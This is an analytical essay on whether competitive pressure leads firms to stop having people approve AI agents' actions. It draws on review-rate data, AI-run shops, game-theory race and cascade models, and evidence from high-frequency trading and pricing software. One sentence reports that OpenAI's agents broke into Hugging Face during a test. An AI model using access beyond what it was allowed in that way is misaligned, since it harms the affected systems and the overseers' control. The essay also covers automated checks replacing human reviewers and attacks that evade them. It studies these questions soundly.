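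Other developers have gone further. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but that gap disappears when contributors are weighted by how much they contribute. The large drop was among people who run fleets of agents. Humans reviewed less than 30 per cent of their changes, compared with about 50 per cent in early 2024. Their work got relatively little review even before the agents arrived, so the least cautious developers may have been the first to run fleets.

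The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October 2026, OpenAI's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher per day. At the busiest point of the day, most researchers had at least four agents running at once. Nobody can approve every step four agents take. The researchers can still judge the results, and in interviews they complained about "AI slop".

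### How often AI succeeds alone

A firm that drops approval also needs an AI that can finish the work. OpenAI estimated that the share of delegated research tasks its agents completed without help rose between March and October 2026, from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may have come from its researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

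A success rate of 46 per cent is too low for most unsupervised work, unless failures do little harm and are easy to spot. The payoff model assumes that every task without a serious error earns $10. If only 46 per cent of tasks earned anything, with or without a reviewer, the break-even point against a firm with one reviewer would fall from $1,918 to about $930. It would fall further if the reviewer rescued some of the failed tasks.

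The evaluator METR measures the same ability with standard tasks. An AI's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and finds that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 it was about one hour.

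These figures show very fast progress, but an employer would hardly leave a worker unsupervised for 27 hours with only an even chance of success. Real work is also messier than a test. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the task length extrapolated from METR's chart is 33 times the length that AI completes 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI.

AI is weakest where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A firm that removed people from this kind of work would be leaving it to models that do it worse.

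### Shops without human managers

The most direct trials of AI running a business unsupervised come from Andon Labs, the company behind the San Francisco shop Andon Market. It gave its AI agent, Luna, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna made mistakes with the employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*), including one for too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

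Fortune (2026) reported that by June, Andon Labs was running shops and cafés where AI agents made all the decisions and people did the physical work. A lead agent acted as chief executive, and other agents handled purchases and messages to customers. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers.

These trials show that AI can do most of the separate tasks of managing a small business, but not that it does so at a profit. They also could not show that going without a human manager is an advantage, because there was no identical shop whose owner approved the orders. Such a shop might well have done better, since reading one large order for candles takes a minute and could save thousands of dollars. A shop could keep human approval for big purchases and let the AI make smaller decisions, such as the price of a tote bag.

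### The objection that poorly controlled AI is bad business

This is roughly what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI. In reply to the second premise, they argue that a poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes to be good business, so the market will favour companies that keep control.

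This argument has some support. California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. OpenAI's researchers put 77 per cent more work into safety and alignment between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI attributed the rise partly to the aftermath of an incident in July, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Both companies faced consequences for a failure of control, although in Cruise's case a regulator intervened.

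In the payoff model, the objection means that L is usually high and that the firm pays most of it. That is plausible for decisions that are few and large. If an AI proposes a $50,000 contract and review reduces the chance of losing the whole sum by 0.4 percentage points, the review is worth $200, which is probably more than it costs to have a manager read the contract. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, even in auto mode. The objection also holds for work that depends on judgement, because AI is currently worse at it.

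The commercial argument is much less convincing for work that consists of many small steps, where software can detect a mistake quickly and somebody can undo it. Much programming is like this, and the firms described above have reduced human review of it without obvious harm. They kept some control because automated checks took over much of the reviewing. Customers and shareholders may reward control, but they have no particular reason to insist that a person exercises it. Suppose an automated check costs almost nothing and stops 89 per cent of serious errors. If each error costs $2,500, the firm in the payoff model would earn $8,625 a day with the automated check, compared with $3,500 with ten human reviewers. Companies could therefore stop asking people for approval even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that uncontrolled AI is bad business.

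The 89 per cent figure comes from commands Anthropic chose because they were clearly dangerous, and an automated check may do worse against subtler mistakes. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, the check still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic had improved it. If the check blocks Claude Code three times in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so a person remains available but sees only what the software passes on.

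The objection fails most clearly where someone else pays for the mistakes, as in the example of the firm that bears 30 per cent of its losses. Spam and careless debt collection are likely cases. A firm can also profit for years from work that will eventually ruin it. For example, an error might happen once in a million tasks and cost $12.5 million. The expected loss is $12.50 per task, so work that earns $10 a task loses money on average. But a firm that does 1,000 tasks a day has a 69 per cent chance of avoiding the error for its first year, while earning $10,000 a day. Its rivals see only that it has saved on managers and is making money. If the error then happens when the firm has $1 million left, the firm goes bankrupt and other people absorb the remaining $11.5 million.

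Better AI also makes dropping approval pay at higher losses per error. Suppose the unsupervised error rate in the payoff model halved to 0.25 per cent while the rate with review stayed at 0.1 per cent. A firm facing losses of $2,500 per error would then earn $3,750 a day without approval, compared with a loss of $2,500 a day at the old error rate. With ten reviewers it would earn slightly less, $3,500. Firms may respond by giving AI larger decisions, which raises L and gives them a reason to keep a manager involved. An owner who no longer checks quotes for single loads might still want to read a contract for a year's freight.

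## How one actor's choice spreads to the rest

Suppose the tenth freight firm has dropped human approval and now earns more than the other nine. According to the third premise, its practice will spread. The tenth firm may outgrow its rivals, which would probably take many years, or the rivals may copy it, which could take weeks. Economists have also explained why firms might follow even when all of them would earn more if none did.

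### Replacement

Replacement does not require any firm to change its policy. Let x be the market share of the firms with unsupervised AI, and let s be the difference between their yearly growth rate and that of the supervised firms. The ratio x/(1 − x) compares the sizes of the two groups, and its natural logarithm rises by s each year:

ln(x/(1 − x)) after t years = ln(x/(1 − x)) at the start + st

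The logarithm is about −4.6 when the unsupervised firms have 1 per cent of the market and zero when they have half, so they need 4.6/s years to grow from 1 per cent to half.

| Growth advantage s | From 1% to half the market | From 10% to half the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92 years | 44 years |
| 0.2 | 23 years | 11 years |
| 1 | 4.6 years | 2.2 years |

A firm that becomes more efficient by dropping human approval keeps gaining share only if it keeps turning that advantage into growth, for example by spending its extra profit on more trucks every year. If a one-time 25 per cent gain in productivity makes the firm 25 per cent larger, a share of 1 per cent rises to about 1.2 per cent and stays there.

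Hendrycks's argument from natural selection therefore needs a large and lasting advantage. With an advantage of s = 0.05, the technology and the law would change many times before the unsupervised firms had half the market. Replacement is a more serious threat in a market with only ten firms, where one firm may start with a tenth of the sales, or in a new industry where firms can double in size every year.

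### Imitation

A firm can copy a rival's policy much faster than it can take the rival's customers. Each owner has a threshold, which is the share of other owners that must stop requiring human approval of their AI's actions before that owner does the same. Suppose an owner loses $1,000 a day for every rival that skips approval to offer instant quotes, and expects unsupervised errors to cost $3,500 a day. That owner will keep requiring approval when there are three such rivals and drop it when there are four.

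The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used thresholds to explain riots, strikes and the spread of inventions. Let r(t) be the share of actors that have joined by time t, and F(r) the share whose threshold is r or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the spread stops when F(r) = r.

Suppose each of 100 firms will drop approval once a certain number of other firms have, and that these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The firm with threshold 0 drops approval first, the firm with threshold 1 follows, then the firm with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have dropped it. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first firm would still drop approval, but no other firm would follow. A survey of the owners would hardly distinguish the two groups.

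The result also holds when the thresholds are less tidy. Granovetter considered thresholds that follow a normal distribution with an average of 25 per cent. About 6 actors in 100 end up joining when the standard deviation is just under 12.2 points, and nearly all join when it is just above. The average owner is equally cautious in both cases, but the slightly wider spread produces enough early movers to set off the rest.

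Some groups can settle at either a low or a high level of adoption, a finding that *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* attributes to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied similar models in the 1970s. If firms' thresholds average 25 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, fewer than 1 firm in 100 drops approval when none has done so at the start. But if a new law or a fashion temporarily raised the share to 20 per cent, past the tipping point of about 14 per cent, it would keep rising to nearly 100. A short-lived enthusiasm like the rush to register automatons could therefore make the practice spread in a market where it had seemed unable to.

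A gap in the thresholds also protects less than the example of 100 firms suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to such gaps. Suppose each of the 99 firms still using approval has a 1 per cent chance per year of dropping it for an unrelated reason, such as a new manager or a careless software setting. The chance that at least one drops it within a year is 63 per cent. If that firm keeps the new policy long enough for others to notice, there are two firms without approval and the cascade resumes.

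Replacement can also close the gap if owners respond to the market share of unsupervised firms rather than their number. A single firm with 1 per cent of the market and a growth advantage of 0.2 reaches 2 per cent in about three and a half years. Owners with a threshold of 2 per cent then follow, which raises the share further and prompts owners with higher thresholds to do the same. A growth advantage too small for unsupervised firms to take over a market within a generation could still set off a cascade within a few years.

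Nobody has measured these thresholds for dropping human approval, so the model can't be used to predict whether a particular industry will tip. It does give reason to doubt the common reassurance that the practice will stay rare because most companies say they want to keep people in charge, and equal reason to doubt that if one firm succeeds in dropping human approval, all the others will too.

### Delegating to an aggressive agent

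Besides working faster or costing less, unsupervised AI can benefit a firm because rivals know that nobody will restrain it. Economists call this strategic delegation. An owner hands decisions to an agent with a different goal, and rivals who can see this adjust their behaviour. John Vickers described the effect in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd analysed it in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) for owners who choose how to reward their managers.

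Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to produce. Firm 1 produces q₁, firm 2 produces q₂, and the price is P = 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. If both firms maximise profit, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9.

If firm 1 delegates to an agent that maximises profit plus w times output, the agent produces more than a profit-maximiser would, and firm 2's best response is to cut its own output to limit the fall in price. Firm 1's owner earns the most by setting w = 1/4. Firm 1 then produces 1/2 and firm 2 produces 1/4, so the price falls to 1/4. Firm 1 earns 1/8, more than before, and firm 2 earns only 1/16.

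Firm 2 has the same opportunity. If both owners delegate, each chooses w = 1/5, each firm produces 2/5 and the price falls to 1/5. Each firm earns 2/25, or 0.08, compared with 0.111 when neither delegates. Neither owner can earn more by being the only one to stop delegating, because the rival's agent would still produce aggressively.

The threat is credible only if the owner cannot easily overrule the agent. If a manager at firm 1 had to approve each production order, firm 2 could expect the manager to block orders that lowered firm 1's profit, so it would have less reason to give way. Human approval can therefore put a firm at a disadvantage even if it takes no time and costs nothing.

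However, the effect occurs only under narrow conditions. Rivals must know what the agent is trying to do. Fershtman and Judd also show that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows, because one firm's aggression then has little influence on the others. The distortion reverses when firms with differentiated products compete on price rather than quantity. Each owner then wants an agent that keeps prices high, because rivals respond by raising theirs. Both firms gain from delegating, and their customers pay more.

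The freight firms compete mainly on quotes, so the price-competition version probably fits them better. Delegation could still spread among them, but because they share an interest in it rather than because they fear falling behind. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) extends the theory to firms that choose the settings of their pricing algorithms, so choosing software becomes a strategic move.

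An agent that nobody can overrule may also help a group to cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which a group had to reach a common goal or risk a loss. Groups succeeded more often when their members chose or programmed an agent in advance, because they could not then change their minds in response to others. Delegation can also lead to more selfish behaviour and cheating, the same review warns, so its effect depends on what people commit the agent to do.

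### Races with a choice of safety level

In another group of models, companies race to develop powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. These models apply to human approval if one treats it as a precaution that slows a company down.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a race to build AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

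Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level σ by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth σe. The cost is a higher risk of disaster if the team wins, which it would have done anyway with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when σe/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

σ = µ/(en)

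or full safety if this figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety. When µ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting, and teams take more care.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The figures below come from the model's formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2, so the greatest possible difference in skill counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What teams know about capabilities | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
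|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information about rivals raises the risk because a leader who knows that another team is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. With five teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, halving the enmity between them cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams, which usually raises the risk, lowers it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win a race against many others.

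These teams choose their safety level once. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead let firms change their choice by copying rivals that earn more. A safe firm needs W rounds to finish the race, and the winner receives a prize B. An unsafe firm moves v times as fast but loses everything with probability p.

When the prize outweighs all other income, two safe firms each earn B/2W per round on average, and two unsafe firms each earn (1 − p)vB/2W. So both firms do better by being safe if p > 1 − 1/v. But a safe firm that races an unsafe one gets almost nothing, while the unsafe firm wins the whole prize if it avoids the setback. Because of these mixed races, imitation favours safety only if p > 1 − 1/(3v).

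If unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast, cutting corners benefits both the individual firm and the group when the risk is below 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, firms stop cutting corners even without regulation. Between these limits, all firms would do better by being safe, but they copy whichever unsafe firm won the last race. With more than two firms, the upper limit rises because a larger group is more likely to include a firm that ignores safety and wins.

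Han and colleagues also added conditionally safe firms, which start safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. In a short race for a large prize, this did not change the limits. In a long race, where the income from each round matters more than the prize, safe and conditionally safe firms did much better if the risk of a setback or of detection was high enough.

The freight market is closer to the long race, because it has no finish line and a firm that loses a contract today can win another tomorrow. That is a reason not to apply the most alarming results about AI development directly to ordinary businesses. But the risk in the worked example of the long race was 60 per cent, far higher than most firms would face from letting AI approve a quote. Firms would have less reason to keep their precautions when the risk is small and they are unlikely to be caught.

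*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a race of this kind. A safe step advanced a company by 1 unit and an unsafe step by 1.5, and a race lasted nine rounds on average. The models' policies were more extreme and less varied than people's. If many owners asked the same few models whether to drop approval, the owners might end up with similar thresholds, and an industry could then drop approval all at once or not at all.

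### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Firms may drop human approval even when they would all be better off if everyone kept it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains by dropping approval whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, each firm prefers to keep approval if the others keep it, but not if they drop it. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

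The delegation example is a prisoner's dilemma. To make the figures easier to read, let a profit of 1/9 be $400 a day. The last two rows of the table add a shared loss of $75 a day, which both firms suffer if either drops approval. This loss might come from customers who stop trusting the whole industry after one firm's accident.

| Daily profit of a firm that | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
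|---|---|---|
| keeps approval | $400 | $225 |
| drops approval | $450 | $288 |
| keeps approval, with the shared loss | $400 | $150 |
| drops approval, with the shared loss | $375 | $213 |

Without the shared loss, a firm that drops approval earns $50 more a day if its rival keeps it and $63 more if its rival drops it. A promise to keep approval does little, because each firm would earn more by breaking its own promise even if it fully believed the other's. To prevent this, the firms need a penalty of more than $63 a day for dropping approval, or some other change in what they earn.

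With the shared loss, a firm that expects its rival to keep approval earns $400 by keeping it too and only $375 by dropping it. No penalty is needed to make the firms keep approval, but each will do so only if it is at least 72 per cent sure that the other will too. An inspector who could confirm that both firms still use approval would solve the problem in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the inspector would only tell each firm that it could gain by dropping approval while its rival kept it.

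A small minority can easily undermine cooperation in a stag hunt. Suppose ten firms face the same payoffs, and one defector is enough to cause the shared loss and take the business. To hold back, each firm must then be 72 per cent sure that all nine others will too. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 96 per cent likely to hold back.

A prisoner's dilemma is easier to escape when the firms face it repeatedly. Suppose each firm keeps approval until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that drops approval first gains $50 once and loses $112 in every later period. Keeping approval is worthwhile if a dollar in the next period is worth at least 31 cents now. That condition is easy to meet when firms can see each other's policies and respond within weeks. The threat of retaliation is much less convincing when there are many firms or when outsiders cannot observe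 their policies.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps the full saving on wages, but the dismissed workers spend less, and that loss of sales is spread over all *N* firms in the industry. Suppose AI saves *a* dollars per task, the lost spending is *ℓ* dollars per task, and *k* measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. Each firm then automates a share (*a* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, which is more than the share that would maximise the firms' joint profit, (*a* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

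In an example with seven firms, a wage of 1, a saving of 0.7, lost spending of 0.35 and k = 1, each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although they would all earn more if each automated 35 per cent. A monopolist would automate only 35 per cent, because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself. If automation meets no difficulties and the lost spending exceeds the saving, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma and each replaces its entire workforce. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement would be self-enforcing, but that a tax on each automated task would work.

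The paper is about replacing workers rather than letting AI act without approval, and dismissing a few managers would hardly reduce an industry's sales. But the same reasoning applies wherever a firm keeps the savings from unsupervised AI while its rivals share the damage. The model also has firms choose only once, so it leaves out the threat of retaliation, which can sustain restraint when firms choose repeatedly.

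*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reaches a similar result for firms that can use a rise in productivity either to produce more or to work fewer hours. Any firm with at most half the market does at least as well by producing more, whatever its rivals do, even when all the firms would be better off if they all cut hours instead. Only a firm with more than half the market may have a reason to cut hours alone.

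Some AI companies describe their own position as a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

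*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that push a technology forward, where each step may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each sees immediately when the other stops and trusts it to act rationally, the race ends at a predictable point. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain. The same happens when each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is the type that never stops, even if that suspicion is wrong.

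This is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because that result concerns knowledge of a rival's capability, which lets a team see when cutting corners could decide the race. Knowing that a rival has stopped lets a firm stop too. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that when detection is faster, a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so at intermediate levels of trust a modest improvement in detection can undermine an early stop.

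A later model by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and firms run a risk only when their technology gets ahead of it. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 5 per cent if both keep pace with safety research. Racing is then worse for both once the yearly risk of disaster exceeds about 5 per cent, the extra growth from racing. That does not guarantee that they will slow down. In the equilibria the paper studies, firms race when the risk is low, may either race or hold back when it is intermediate, and hold back when it is high. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

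Even a very large shared danger restrains a firm only if the firm can reduce the danger by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which firms deploy early however large the catastrophe might be. The stag hunt table shows how this can happen. If the shared loss were $7,500 instead of $75, a firm whose rival had already dropped approval would still earn $63 more by dropping it too, because it could no longer prevent the loss.

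*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). It argues that the benefits of winning are smaller and the risks of racing greater than people usually assume, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The dispute is about the size of these benefits and risks, which nobody has measured for most uses of unsupervised AI.

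### When a minority stays a minority

The practice stops spreading if the advantage shrinks to zero as more firms adopt it. If the tenth freight firm wins mainly the customers who want quotes at night, a second firm that drops approval has to share those customers with it. If the growth advantage starts at 0.2 and falls steadily to zero when unsupervised firms have 30 per cent of the market, their share levels off there. That limit is not permanent, because an AI that makes fewer errors will appeal to customers who would not have trusted an earlier one.

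Sheltered markets can also contain the practice. A haulier with the only licence for a port, or with customers who have used it for decades, loses little to a faster rival elsewhere. The practice also needs early movers in each separate market. Granovetter calculated what happens when groups of 100 form at random from a population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. In 51 per cent of the groups, nobody acts or only one person does, although all 100 would act in a group with exactly one person at each threshold. The practice could therefore take over some regional freight markets and barely appear in others. A national company that competes in all of them would weaken that protection.

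Customers may be willing to pay more for supervised work. In the earlier payoff model, when serious errors cost $500 each, the firm without human approval earned $2 more per task than the firm with ten reviewers. That advantage would disappear if customers paid $12 instead of $10 for work that a person had approved. A buyer of legal advice might well pay the extra $2, but a buyer of overnight parcel delivery probably would not. Customers would also need some way to tell that the review was real.

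Many owners may wait to see how the first firm fares. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can make firms deploy AI too early, to gain the advantage of being first, but also too late, because each would rather learn from a rival's experiment than run its own. If one firm in ten goes first and its AI signs a ruinous contract, the other nine can learn from the mistake. If the AI does well, waiting will only have delayed the spread, and the nine may then all follow within a short time.

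A firm may also have internal reasons to leave decisions with its staff. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes research in which employees stop gathering useful information once an AI makes most of the decisions. For example, a freight manager who no longer approves contracts has little reason to find out which haulier is about to go bankrupt. The firm can then do better by keeping people in charge, even if the AI makes better predictions. It has this reason to keep human approval only while the AI cannot get the same information another way.

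Finally, rivals may be able to match the productivity without letting AI act independently. A Lawfare article argues that AI knowledge leaks quickly and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let an early leader keep its market. The nine cautious firms could buy the same model as the tenth, use it to prepare each contract for review, and ask managers to look only at what is unusual. In the payoff model with errors at $500, halving the cost of review from $4 to $2 a task removes the advantage as completely as a $2 premium would.

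A cautious firm might keep human approval and still match its rivals by copying their software. This idea is a modest version of the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that actors with good values can copy any successful strategy of their rivals and so suffer no lasting disadvantage. It is plausible where people are slow because their tools are poor. It fails where any human decision takes too long, as in high-speed trading, or where a firm has an advantage because its rivals know that nobody will overrule its AI. A cautious firm can copy the software there, but it cannot match the result without giving up human approval.

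## Evidence from automated trading and pricing

High-speed trading has gone furthest in removing people from individual decisions. In the 1990s, people still handled most financial transactions, but trading in the major markets is now almost entirely electronic. Many retailers also let software set their prices. In both markets, firms under competitive pressure stopped having people approve each decision, though general-purpose AI did not cause either change. Economists have measured some of the results.

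### The race for stale prices

A trading firm's offer on an exchange stays open until somebody accepts it or the firm cancels it. Suppose a firm offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for $100 each. The price of S&P 500 futures then jumps in Chicago, which means the fund's shares are now worth $100.10. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms send messages to buy at $100. The exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the firm loses 10 cents a share if a buy message arrives before its cancellation. Even if all the firms see the news at the same moment and have equally fast computers, one message still arrives first.

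Budish, Cramton and Shim showed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that the exchange's rules create the profit behind this race, because a firm can make money from public information just by being slightly faster. Firms therefore keep spending on speed, for example on microwave links between cities. Anyone who posts an offer has to charge investors more to cover losses from stale prices. The paper estimated that this kind of trading in just one pair, S&P 500 futures and a matching fund, was worth about $75 million a year.

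Ordinary exchange data leave out failed messages, so they show only the winners of these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. For the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares.

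The average race was worth about £2, but the total came to about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. That is roughly £5 for every £100,000 traded, which an ordinary saver would hardly notice. Aquilina and colleagues also note that the overall move to electronic markets made trading cheaper.

A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a change on a screen, which is at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin, so a firm that required human approval would lose every race. The second premise, that dropping approval gives an advantage, is clearly true here.

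But slower firms survived. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, yet firms outside the top six had posted 58 per cent of the volume the winners took. Aquilina and colleagues show how this can happen. Suppose five equally fast firms compete in races worth £2 each. A slow firm that posts offers loses £2 in every race. A fast firm that posts offers cancels in time in one race out of five, so it loses £1.60 on average, but it also gives up the 40p it could expect to win by chasing other firms' stale offers. Both therefore need to earn £2 per race from the gap between their buying and selling prices. With that gap, the slow firm breaks even and the fast one makes 40p. The slower firms almost certainly use software too, so their survival doesn't mean human traders could still compete.

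### Failures at machine speed

On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account of what followed. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began to resell them to one another. In about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading counted as volume, so it raised the amount the program aimed to sell.

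Within 14 minutes of the start, buy orders had fallen below 1 per cent of that morning's level. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the contract's price stabilised and began to recover. But many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

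Kirilenko and colleagues examined trading accounts in the futures market and found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. A person had chosen to sell regardless of price, and the other firms' software traded as usual. The market could collapse without any program malfunctioning or working against its owner. This was a passive loss of control, though it lasted less than an hour.

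In late July 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital incorrectly installed new code in the system that sent its orders to the market. The mistake reactivated a defective function that the firm had left in the system for years. On 1 August, the system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day.

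Knight's owners bore the loss, so the firm had a strong financial reason to control its software. It escaped bankruptcy only because a group of investors rescued it, and it later merged with another trading firm, Getco, as Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports. The case supports the objection that poorly controlled automation is bad business. But the industry did not restore human approval afterwards, and the London races took place three years later.

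### Pricing software in shops and petrol stations

Retailers also compete on speed, but over hours and days rather than microseconds. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online sellers. Two sellers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday mornings. For the same products, the daily seller charged 10 per cent more than the fastest seller, and the weekly sellers about 30 per cent more.

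Suppose a seller that changes its prices weekly charges $10 and a faster rival charges $9. If the weekly seller cuts its price to $9.50, the rival's software undercuts it within the hour, so the cut wins few customers. The weekly seller does better by keeping its price high, which lets the rival charge more than it otherwise would and still be cheaper. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown stress that the firms are not colluding. Their simulation suggests that pricing software raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, with especially large gains for the faster sellers.

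These results support the second premise but not the third, that the practice spreads to everyone. In Brown and MacKay's model, a firm earns more if it changes its prices at a different frequency from its rivals, whether higher or lower. A slow seller benefits from the weaker competition and does not need to buy the fastest software. In their later model, from *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, one firm with a faster algorithm can push prices up substantially even if its rival only maximises short-run profit.

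Unsupervised pricing can also go badly wrong. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon booksellers, one of which charged 0.9983 times its rival's price for a book, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each full round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book reached nearly $24 million.

Pricing software became widely available to Germany's thousands of petrol stations in 2017, but stations did not announce when they started using it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of four such signs appeared within four weeks, according to Clark and Ershov (2023), who summarise the research in an article with the same title. About a fifth of stations met this test.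 The software's developers say most users let it run without human intervention.

A station with good local managers might both adopt early and earn more, so the economists used adoption across each station's brand to estimate the effect of the software itself. Adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by about 15 per cent on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, Assad and colleagues estimated the increase for pairs of stations at 28 per cent, so the size of the increase is less certain than the pattern of where margins rose.

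This pattern differs from the one in the freight example. When only one station in a two-station market adopted automated pricing, margins stayed the same, so there is no sign that the first adopter gained at its rival's expense. Once both had adopted it, each station cut its price immediately when the other did, so neither had much to gain from starting a price war. The stations had a shared interest in automation, as in the delegation model with price competition, and drivers paid higher prices as a result.

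### What limited the damage

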